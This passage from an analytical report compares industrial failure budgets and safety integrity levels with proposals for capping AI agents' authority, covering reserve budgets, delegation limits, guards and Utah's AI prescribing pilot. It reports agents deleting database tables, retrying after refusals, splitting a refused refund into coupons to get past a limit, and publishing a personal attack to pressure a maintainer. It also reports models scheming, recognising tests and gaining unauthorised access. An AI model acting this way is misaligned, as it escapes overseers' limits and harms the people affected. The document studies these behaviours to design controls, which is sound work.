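The owner could limit the probability of a mistake, as a SIL does. The owner could also limit the size of each payment, or the total the agent may pay out in a day. These payment limits work even if nobody knows the agent's error rate. The trip has no close equivalent, because no setting in the logic solver makes a rupture smaller.

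### A threshold that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take alone. An action belongs to the envelope if it does what the user asked, relies on permitted evidence, follows a permitted method and falls within the agent's role. Software often has to infer these conditions from text, so it can only estimate the probability that they hold. The agent may act if

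Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as R rises.

Researchers give the example of an agent that rebooks an employee's flight. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare costs at most $200 more. It must use seat availability data less than 15 minutes old, and it has to ask a person about any international trip.

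Armesto and Kolb give no values for the threshold, but one could choose them using the logic of LOPA. To limit the expected loss from unauthorised actions to $2 per action, an action that could lose $200 would need a 99% probability of being authorised, and one that could lose $20,000 would need 99.99%. Of the proposals for agents, this is the closest to a SIL. It lets the agent do minor tasks on modest evidence but requires much stronger evidence for serious ones, provided that someone can estimate the probabilities.

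A threshold for single actions does not limit the combined risk of many actions. If an agent takes 100 independent actions, each with a 99% probability of meeting the conditions, the probability that all of them do is only 37%. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a check on the whole sequence, which covers cumulative risk and separation of duties. Under separation of duties, for example, a company may let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in the same process. They do not specify how to calculate cumulative risk, and they report no tests. They outline an experiment that would give agents tasks in which one condition no longer holds, for example because a travel policy is outdated, and count how often the agents act anyway.

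### Fixed ceilings

An agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it reads an ambiguous message as a request for a refund. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, therefore propose a rule for customer-facing agents that ignores confidence altogether. They call it bounded action authority. The agent may act alone only if

v ≤ κ

where v is the consequence of the action, usually in money, and κ is a fixed ceiling. Larger actions go to a person for approval. People outside the team that develops the agent review the ceiling, which should be lower for agents that act without review and for actions that are hard to undo.

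Many small payments can still add up to a large loss, so a second ceiling limits the total over a period such as a day. An agent that exceeds it loses its authority to act alone until people review the case. Aldridge and Krawciw also want companies to add up the exposure of all agents that use the same underlying model, because one update from the supplier could introduce the same error into every agent. This would be a common cause failure, like a single fault that disables redundant valves together.

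The main advantage of fixed ceilings is that ordinary software can enforce them with addition and comparison. But they do not limit how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent with a $1,000 daily ceiling could wrongly spend the full amount every day, losing $365,000 a year without ever exceeding the ceiling.

Aldridge and Krawciw define the ceilings but do not test them, although they tested other parts of their framework on synthetic data. As evidence that companies need such limits, they cite cases in which a chatbot went beyond its intended role and committed a company to something, including one in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. A ceiling on payments would not by itself stop a chatbot from making a costly promise.

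*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes letting an agent with a good record gain authority within a range the user sets. Only a new grant from the user can raise the top of that range, because an agent may be able to manufacture evidence of its own competence. For example, a refund agent that started with a limit of $20 might earn a limit of $100, but the user would have to approve anything higher.

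*Governed Individuation* (2026) considers an agent that keeps learning, whose learned part may propose actions but cannot change the ceiling or the program that enforces it. The paper proves that the probability of the agent exceeding its ceiling then depends only on errors in the program that checks actions and on the security of the cryptography, however wrong the agent's learned rules are. The checking program plays the same role as the guard around a learned controller. The proof does not cover mistakes below the ceiling, such as a small refund to the wrong customer.

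### A reserve that runs down

Chen (2026) borrows from insurance in *Insuring Every Action*. A separate program between the agent and its tools handles each proposed action as follows.

1. It classifies the action by its effect, such as reading data, changing a record, deleting something, paying money or making a commitment to an outsider.
2. It calculates a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative. For a large refund, the safe alternative is a draft for a person to approve.
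3. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the program deducts it and issues a permit for that action only.
4. If the reserve does not fit, the program takes the safe alternative or refers the case to a person.

The program does not return the reserve to the budget even if the action turns out to be harmless. The budget therefore limits total exposure, but the size of each reserve depends on a failure probability. If the owner accepts a 5% chance that losses ever exceed the reserves over 100 actions, each reserve can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the loss estimates.

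The "authority frontier" is Chen's term for the relationship between the budget and the share of authority it releases. More serious actions generally count for more in this share. The table shows the budgets needed in four test environments, in units of reserve.

| Environment | Test data | To release 50% | To release 75% | To release 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 651 | 867 |
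| Online retail | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The database needed 22 times the budget of the refund simulator to release half the authority. Chen attributes the difference to how hard the most serious actions are to reverse. It also reflects the number of units the program assigns to each action. The program sets a reserve of about 6,400 units for deleting a database table, so a much smaller budget could never permit the deletion.

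In the refund simulator, an agent without controls lost $302 on average. A fixed cap on each action released 75% of the agent's authority but lowered the loss only to $287. A reserve budget of 700 units released 77% and lowered the loss to $147. With a budget of 1,000 units, the program permitted everything and the loss returned to $302. The simulator also charges for wrongly refusing customers, so a program that blocked everything would not score well. The results come from five invented scenarios, so they illustrate the method but do not predict a real shop's losses.

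For the database, the budget's effect changed more abruptly. At 6,250 units, no run deleted a table. At 6,500 units, 53% did, and the average loss was $947, close to the $988 to $1,226 that the three models in the test lost without controls.

The retail and airline tests replayed old recordings, so they could not show how an agent would respond to a refusal. Chen therefore ran a small live test in which three models worked on a real database, with five runs for each of two tasks. A budget of 500 units prevented all losses in all 30 runs. That budget was too small for the damaging actions, so the result shows that the program could block them, but not that it assigned the right number of units to each action. After a first refusal at this budget, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 more risky actions on average. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted an important table in all five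 runs, and the third did so in two.

### One refund agent under two schemes

Repeated attempts matter because an agent may find a cheaper way to the same result. In an early version of Chen's program, coupons of up to $50 needed no reserve. An agent could therefore replace a refused $500 refund with ten $50 coupons. The corrected version adds up what each customer has received within a period, E, and calculates

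reserve = 1.5 × (E − $50), or zero if E is below $50

The table compares this rule, using the test's budget of 500 per customer, to illustrative fixed ceilings of $100 per action and $1,000 per day. Each row starts with unused budgets.

| What the agent tries to pay | Fixed ceilings | Reserve budget |
|---|---|---|
| One $40 refund | Pays | Pays (reserve 0) |
| One $300 refund | Asks a person | Pays (reserve 375) |
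| One $500 refund | Asks a person | Held back (reserve 675) |
| Ten $50 coupons for one customer | Pays all $500 | Held back (reserve 675) |
| An $80 refund to each of 1,000 customers | Pays 12, then stops at $960 | Pays all $80,000 (reserve 45 each) |

The fixed ceilings miss the coupons because the daily limit covers all customers together. The reserve budget misses the mass refund because it keeps a separate account for each customer. A shop could catch both problems by combining the customer accounts with a daily ceiling for the whole agent.

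The reserve rule also has to be applied to the coupons as a set. If the agent requested them one at a time, the first would need no reserve and each later one would add 75, so seven coupons worth $350 would go through before the budget ran out. Chen's program prevents this by pricing the whole set before paying any of it. It can do this only if it has information that more coupons are coming.

A similar gap appeared in the database tests. When an agent used a general-purpose tool to send a command that would delete a table, the program initially set a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000 and let the command through. The corrected version reads such commands before setting the reserve, but it recognises only the patterns in the test.

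### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can pass part of a task to a second agent, which may pass part of it to a third. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a delegation budget that can only shrink at each step. The budget sets ceilings on the number of delegation steps, cumulative potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across different areas, and computing cost.

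The company scores each resource from 0 to 1 for potential damage. If an agent has a ceiling of 0.6 and has already used 0.2, it may use only resources that score 0.4 or less. If it gives a second agent a ceiling of 0.5, that agent inherits the 0.2 already used and may use only resources that score 0.3 or less. Muruaga proves that this rule never lets an agent use a resource that the agent delegating to it could not. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain therefore gains only that agent's limited authority. The proof compares agents along one chain, so ten agents working in parallel would stay within a common total only if they drew on a shared account.

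Muruaga tested the complete system on 3,154 cases, including attacks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Some tests inserted the harmful action directly, so their results did not depend on whether the model resisted. The system reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in one set of tests and blocked all 544 attempts in another. By the formula for failure-free tests, 544 blocked attempts would support a failure probability below about 0.6%, but only for attacks like those in the test. Attacks that destroyed data still succeeded 4% of the time, down from 39%. The share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell by 9 to 14 percentage points.

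Much of this protection seems to come from rules other than the numerical ceilings. One rule prohibits dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email, and another blocks actions unrelated to the declared task. The attack results are therefore weaker evidence for the ceilings, which Muruaga checked separately in 99 delegation scenarios.

### Expected harm and human attention

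Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, budget the expected harm from an AI system over a period:

R = Σ (harm of an outcome × its probability)

Banerjee and Raju divide a system's total budget among its data, hardware and models, and give each a limit. Their program infers from the system's behavior which part is becoming riskier, then restricts the use of that part, but it does not observe the harm or its probability directly. They prove that the system stays within its budget under stated assumptions, and give an illustrative example. They call the division a practical approximation because the parts affect each other.

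An expected-harm budget treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, since both have an expected loss of $10. A company that could not survive the larger loss would need a separate limit for it, just as HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people.

Every scheme that refers difficult cases to people takes up their time. If a shop's agent referred 200 refunds a day and each took three minutes to check, the reviews would take ten hours. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, therefore proposes an "autonomy budget" for programming agents that limits money, risk and human attention together. As evidence that checking is a bottleneck, Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 software developers, in which autonomous agents increased code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. The autonomy budget itself has not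 been tested.

The table classifies the proposals by what they mainly limit.

| Proposal | Main limit | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Armesto and Kolb | Failure probability, stricter for severe actions | Definitions |
| Aldridge and Krawciw | Harm per action and total exposure | Definitions |
| *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* | Harm per action, through a fixed range of permissions | Definitions and proofs |
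| *Governed Individuation* | Harm per action, with a bound on the probability of exceeding the limit | Proofs |
| Chen | Total exposure, with a failure probability for the reserves | Simulation, replayed recordings and a small live test |
| Muruaga | Total exposure along a chain of agents | Proofs and tests with simulated attacks |
| Banerjee and Raju | Total exposure, measured as expected harm | Proofs and an illustrative example |
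| Bhati | Total exposure, together with cost and human attention | Concept |

### Safety levels for whole models

Companies that develop the most capable AI models set limits for a whole model instead of for each action. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels call for stronger safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

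Khlaaf and Myers West (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025) argue that such frameworks fall short of established safety practice, using SILs for comparison. A SIL 2 function must work on at least 99% of demands. By contrast, a developer's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" gives no probability and does not define a catastrophe. The best argument for a numerical limit is that evidence can show when a system fails to meet it.

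Their other objection is that AI developers both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable, although they profit from releasing the model. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis and held that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk but let society decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, the same as HSE's limit for members of the public.

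A developer could reply that it can test a model's capabilities before release, but nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened, so a rule triggered by a capability is at least enforceable. A general-purpose model also faces many kinds of demand, so no single percentage could apply to it. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist that safety depends on the particular use, so their comparison makes a stronger case for numerical limits on specific uses, such as choosing military targets, than for giving a whole model a SIL.

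Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more open to the comparison in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They call the developers' levels a potential analogue of SILs because both specify how much protection a hazard requires. There are still large differences between the developers' levels and SILs.

| | SIL | AI developers' levels |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One safety function | A whole model |
| Starting point | How often an accident would happen and how severe it would be | What the model is capable of |
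| Requirement | A maximum failure probability and suitable development methods | Safeguards for the capability |
| Basis | Industry standards | Voluntary commitments |

Feakins and colleagues want industry standards for the hazards behind each level, similar to ISO 26262 for cars. But they expect many quantitative methods to transfer poorly, because advanced models are complex and do not always respond the same way. Formal verification, for example, is already difficult for much simpler software.

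Some measurements resemble a risk reduction factor. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction would be at the lower edge of SIL 1. But rates measured in test situations that researchers chose do not give a failure probability for ordinary use.

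In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to quantify the risks of a whole AI system. In a nuclear plant, probabilistic risk assessment traces the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and combines the failure rates of the components. The method does not carry over directly to AI, because engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody listed.

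One proposed method starts from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace how each of these could lead to harm in society, then estimate the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook tool combines the results into a report card. The best argument for the method is that a developer who releases a model has already judged its risks acceptable, and written estimates let other people challenge that judgement.

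The bands can become very wide when assessors combine them. If harm requires three steps in a row, and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. LOPA also multiplies rough estimates, but a plant can check some of them against its own records.

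## Does the reasoning behind failure budgets hold for AI agents?

A failure budget for the high-pressure trip relies on assumptions that are at least roughly true of a valve, so engineers rarely need to question them. The table compares the trip with an AI agent that uses a shop's payment, email and database tools to handle customer complaints.

| Assumption | High-pressure trip | Shop's agent | Best available repair |
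|---|---|---|---|
| One defined function | Closes the inlet at high pressure | Does anything its tools permit | Limit the tasks, and send other cases to a person |
| Known safe state | Inlet closed | Stopping halfway may do harm | Use drafts and reversible steps |
| Bounded worst outcome | The vessel ruptures | Depends on what the tools can reach | Remove tools and cap totals |
| Stable behaviour between tests | Parts wear slowly | An update can change everything at once | Fix the version, and retest after changes |
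| Tests that resemble use | A valve cannot recognise a test | A model may recognise one | Check real work as well as tests |
| Independent channels | Valves share some causes of failure | Copies of a model share most of them | Use a checker of a different kind |
| No adversary | Pressure rises by chance | Strangers can write to the agent | Give little authority to agents that read strangers' text |

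### When acting does the harm

The trip can only stop a process. If it does so at the wrong moment, the result is a spurious trip, and a SIL sets no limit on those. An agent, however, can do harm by acting. In a case Anthropic describes, the maintainer of a volunteer project rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

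An agent's wrong actions are therefore dangerous failures. If the shop used the trip's definitions, in which only a failure to act is dangerous, an agent that paid every refund request would have no recorded dangerous failures.

Some systems can cause harm both by acting and by failing to act. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) discusses an AI-assisted update to an automated insulin delivery system. Too much and too little insulin are both dangerous, so off is not a safe state for the system. Its designers would need a separate failure budget for each kind of error, and a backup that keeps delivering a suitable dose.

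### What the agent may do

A plant writes one specification for each safety function. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack a comparable description of their operating conditions and have too many possible applications for anyone to assess all the risks. The shop can partly define its agent's operating conditions by letting it handle only refunds on card payments from the past 90 days, since ordinary software can check both limits.

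Besides defining the task, the shop needs to list the hazards and set a limit for each one. Khlaaf distinguishes a system that does what its owner intended from one that is safe, because carrying out the intention can itself cause harm. For example, an agent may settle a complaint correctly but reveal the customer's address to a seller.

LOPA also requires a known worst outcome, because the tolerable frequency depends on how severe the accident is. The vessel's size and the pipeline pressure limit how much energy a rupture can release. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that harm from AI systems can grow quickly and spread through society. A payment ceiling limits the shop's direct losses, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing a false safety notice to 100,000 customers. Removing the agent's access to bulk email would prevent that.

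### Three billion actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions an hour, any of which could cause the accident in question. In continuous mode, the upper limit for SIL 2 is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the agent may have at most

10⁻⁶ per hour ÷ 1,000 actions per hour = 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per action

By the formula for failure-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion representative actions. One agent would need 340 years to perform them, but 10,000 copies could finish in less than two weeks. The number of tests is therefore a smaller obstacle for software agents than it was for aircraft computers.

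Judging the results is harder. A person who spent one minute on each action would need 50 million hours, or about 25,000 working years. The shop would have to use an automatic judge, and any dangerous actions it missed would weaken the result.

The actions must also be independent. Zhao notes that requests to a language model may share a customer, an incident or a set of retrieved documents. If each group of 100 actions succeeded or failed together, 3 billion actions would count as only 30 million independent ones. They would then support a limit of 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the maximum even for SIL 1.

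Even if one agent passes its test, many agents together may still pose a high total risk. If 10,000 agents each just met the SIL 2 limit, they would together cause an accident every 100 hours. To apply the same limit to the whole group, the company would have to show that each agent fails dangerously at most once in 10¹³ actions.

### Updates and tests

Plant operators can assume that a valve they tested in January is much the same in June, but a supplier's update can alter an AI agent's behaviour overnight. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling a modern AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

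At 1,000 actions an hour, an agent takes about 730,000 actions a month. If every monthly update voids the earlier record, a month without a dangerous failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 4 × 10⁻⁶ per action, which would allow an accident about every ten days.

The shop can keep using one version, but it then misses the supplier's later corrections. Dykstra proposes linking each piece of evidence to the assumptions behind it, so that people withdraw the evidence when an assumption changes. He also suggests measuring "invalidation latency", essentially the delay between the change and the withdrawal. If the model changes every month and the shop takes a week to notice and retest it, the agent works on outdated evidence almost a quarter of the time. This resembles a valve failure that stays hidden until the next proof test. The shop could lower the risk by requiring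 human approval until the retest is complete.

Tests may also fail to predict behaviour in use because the model recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models misbehaved less often but said more often that they were being tested.

If an agent always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, only 300 million of three billion passes are evidence of how it behaves in use. The limit they support is then ten times weaker. In practice nobody knows the percentage, and if the agent recognised every test, none of the passes would be evidence.

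*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if its reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The investigation found that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. A model that mistakes real work for a test could cause real harm.

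### Copies and attackers

A shop might ask a second copy of its model to check each payment, but the copies have the same training and read the same message, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Suppose each copy makes a given mistake once in 1,000 cases. Both would make it once in a million cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in 2,000 if half of the mistakes were shared, so the second copy would only halve the risk. That is a β of 50% in the beta-factor model, higher than the β for shutdown valves at the worst offshore site.

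Buying the second model from another company may not help enough. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problems most prominent in Mythos 5, but got similar results with models from other providers. A program that compares each refund with the original payment record is more clearly independent, because a persuasive message cannot influence it. The shop can also measure how often the checker misses the agent's errors by giving it wrong payments that the agent has already approved.

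Engineers calculate failure probabilities on the assumption that difficult cases arrive by chance. But Dykstra points out that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer its interpretation, for example by hiding an instruction in a document that the agent retrieves.

More tests on ordinary messages would not solve this. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which means protecting it against hostile surroundings. An agent needs a separate argument for each. Dykstra proposes limiting delegated authority so that even a successful attack achieves little. For instance, the agent that reads customers' emails could prepare refunds but have no access to the payment system.

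### Budgeting the guard

The company can set a failure budget for a simple guard instead of for the agent alone. Like the supervisor around a learned robot controller, the guard checks each proposed action against fixed limits and blocks those outside them. While hazardous actions are rare,

accident frequency ≈ rate of hazardous actions × guard's PFDavg

If the agent proposes one hazardous action a year and the guard has a PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻³, the same as the trip's target, an accident happens about once in 200 years. That is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 limit. With the guard, the agent can be allowed to propose one hazardous action in 8.8 million. Showing that it meets this rate takes about 26 million failure-free actions, less than a hundredth of the number needed without the guard.

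An agent that proposes hazardous actions more than once a year puts the guard in high-demand mode. Suppose the guard's hardware has a hidden breakdown once in 50 years, as the shutdown valve does, and a yearly test reveals it. Its PFDavg is 0.01. If the first accident after a breakdown also reveals the fault, and the company repairs the guard at once, then

accident frequency = λDU × [1 − (1 − e^(−hτ)) ÷ hτ]

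where h is the rate of hazardous actions. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a hazardous action arrives between the breakdown and the next test.

| Hazardous actions | Accidents by simple multiplication | Accidents if the first one reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | One in 1,000 years | One in 1,030 years |
| Once a year | One in 100 years | One in 140 years |
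| Once a month | One in 8 years | One in 55 years |
| Once a day | 3.7 a year | One in 50 years |

When hazardous actions occur daily, almost every breakdown leads to an accident. One breakdown in 50 years gives a PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for SIL 2.

The figures in the last column also hold only if people notice the accident. A leaked file, unlike a ruptured vessel, can go unnoticed for months. If nobody noticed the leaks, each breakdown would cause about 180 of them before the next yearly test, and simple multiplication would give the correct average of 3.7 leaks a year.

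A software guard is easier to test often than a valve, because the tests need not interrupt the work. The company could send the guard a harmless imitation of a forbidden action every hour. If these tests revealed every breakdown, and the agent stopped until the guard was repaired, an agent that attempted a hazardous action every day would cause an accident about once in 2,400 years.

Hourly hardware tests would not help with mistakes in the guard's program. If the program misses one in 200 hazardous actions and a hazardous action occurs daily, the result is almost two accidents a year on average. To stay under 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, the program could miss at most one in about 42,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes 125,000 failure-free tests on representative hazardous actions, which is feasible for a narrow rule such as a payment limit.

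Unlike rising pressure in a vessel, an agent may also respond to a refusal by trying again, as the models in Chen's live test did. If an agent tries ten different ways to take the same hazardous action, and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of passing the guard, the chance that at least one passes is about 5%.

These figures apply only to hazards that the guard can detect and stop in time. A guard that checks refunds against payment records cannot detect whether the customer lied about broken goods. If the guard cannot distinguish 10% of harmful actions from legitimate ones, it can reduce accidents at most tenfold, even if it never fails. A program that checks emails after the agent has sent them may detect every false statement without preventing any harm.

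### Smaller tasks and larger records

Most agents do not need permission to take 1,000 dangerous actions an hour. If the shop limits its agent to ten consequential actions a day, the SIL 2 limit rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per action, and 1.25 million failure-free actions are enough to support it. Representative tests are also easier to collect for a narrower task.

The requirement is lower still when an action can be reversed, provided someone notices the mistake in time. If the shop can cancel a refund within 24 hours and catches 90% of wrong refunds in that period, losses from them fall by a factor of ten. A 24-hour cancellation period would help little with a confidential email, because the recipient can read it within minutes.

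Another reply is that widely used agents will soon accumulate enough experience to support strict limits. This depends on counting the right experience, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. The company searched for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

| Records searched | Incidents | Incidents per record |
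|---|---|---|
| 141,000 in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9.2 million that an automatic scan flagged in the wider search | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest. Anthropic made the last search broad to look for further incidents, and did not present the result as a failure rate. All four incidents happened because a misconfiguration had connected a test to the open internet. Records of models with no such connection show little about what a connected model would do, just as years at normal pressure show little about whether the trip's valve will close. The first search also missed the records that contained the fourth incident, so even a careful count can leave out relevant cases. In the wider search, Claude reviewed the flagged records, and it might overlook the same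 problems that misled another Claude model.

Some evidence about how an AI agent behaves is available only from use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared later, during monitored use. The institute therefore favours staged deployment with repeated authorisation.

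Feakins and colleagues object to relying on a system's good behaviour at deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. Their objection matters most where a single failure would be a disaster. Where mistakes are small and people can correct them, monitored use can provide much of the evidence that a system is safe.

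### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying staged authority in medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

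An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The table shows what we could conclude from these reviews if they found no serious errors.

| Patients reviewed | Highest error rate, at 95% confidence | The same, if reviewers miss half of the errors |
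|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla) | 3% | 6% |
| 250 (Doctronic) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 (Nolla) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

The last column matters because Zhao cites a study in which people missed some of language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Doctronic's larger total is also spread over many drugs, with an average of six or seven patients each. A fault affecting only one rarely used drug could easily escape review.

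The 0.6% error rate that 500 patients can support is close to the 0.5% allowed for the high-pressure trip. But the trip faces a demand about once in 100 years, while the prescribing system faces one with every patient. At an error rate of 0.6%, 10,000 patients would receive 60 wrong prescriptions. The same 500 patients would also reveal little about rare harm. If a treatment caused a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 would have one.

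Staged review can still limit the harm while evidence accumulates. After 100 patients without a serious error, an error rate of 3% would mean 12 errors among the next 400. After 500 such patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean 12 among the next 2,000. If each stage raises the total number of patients fivefold, the expected number of errors in the next stage stays at about 12 or fewer, as long as the system and its patients do not change. That many errors may be acceptable while learning how well the system works if they are unsuitable acne creams, but not if they are fatal overdoses.

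The weekly sample has to detect any later deterioration. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and an update introduced an error in 1% of prescriptions, they would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any week. On average, the first would appear after five or six weeks.
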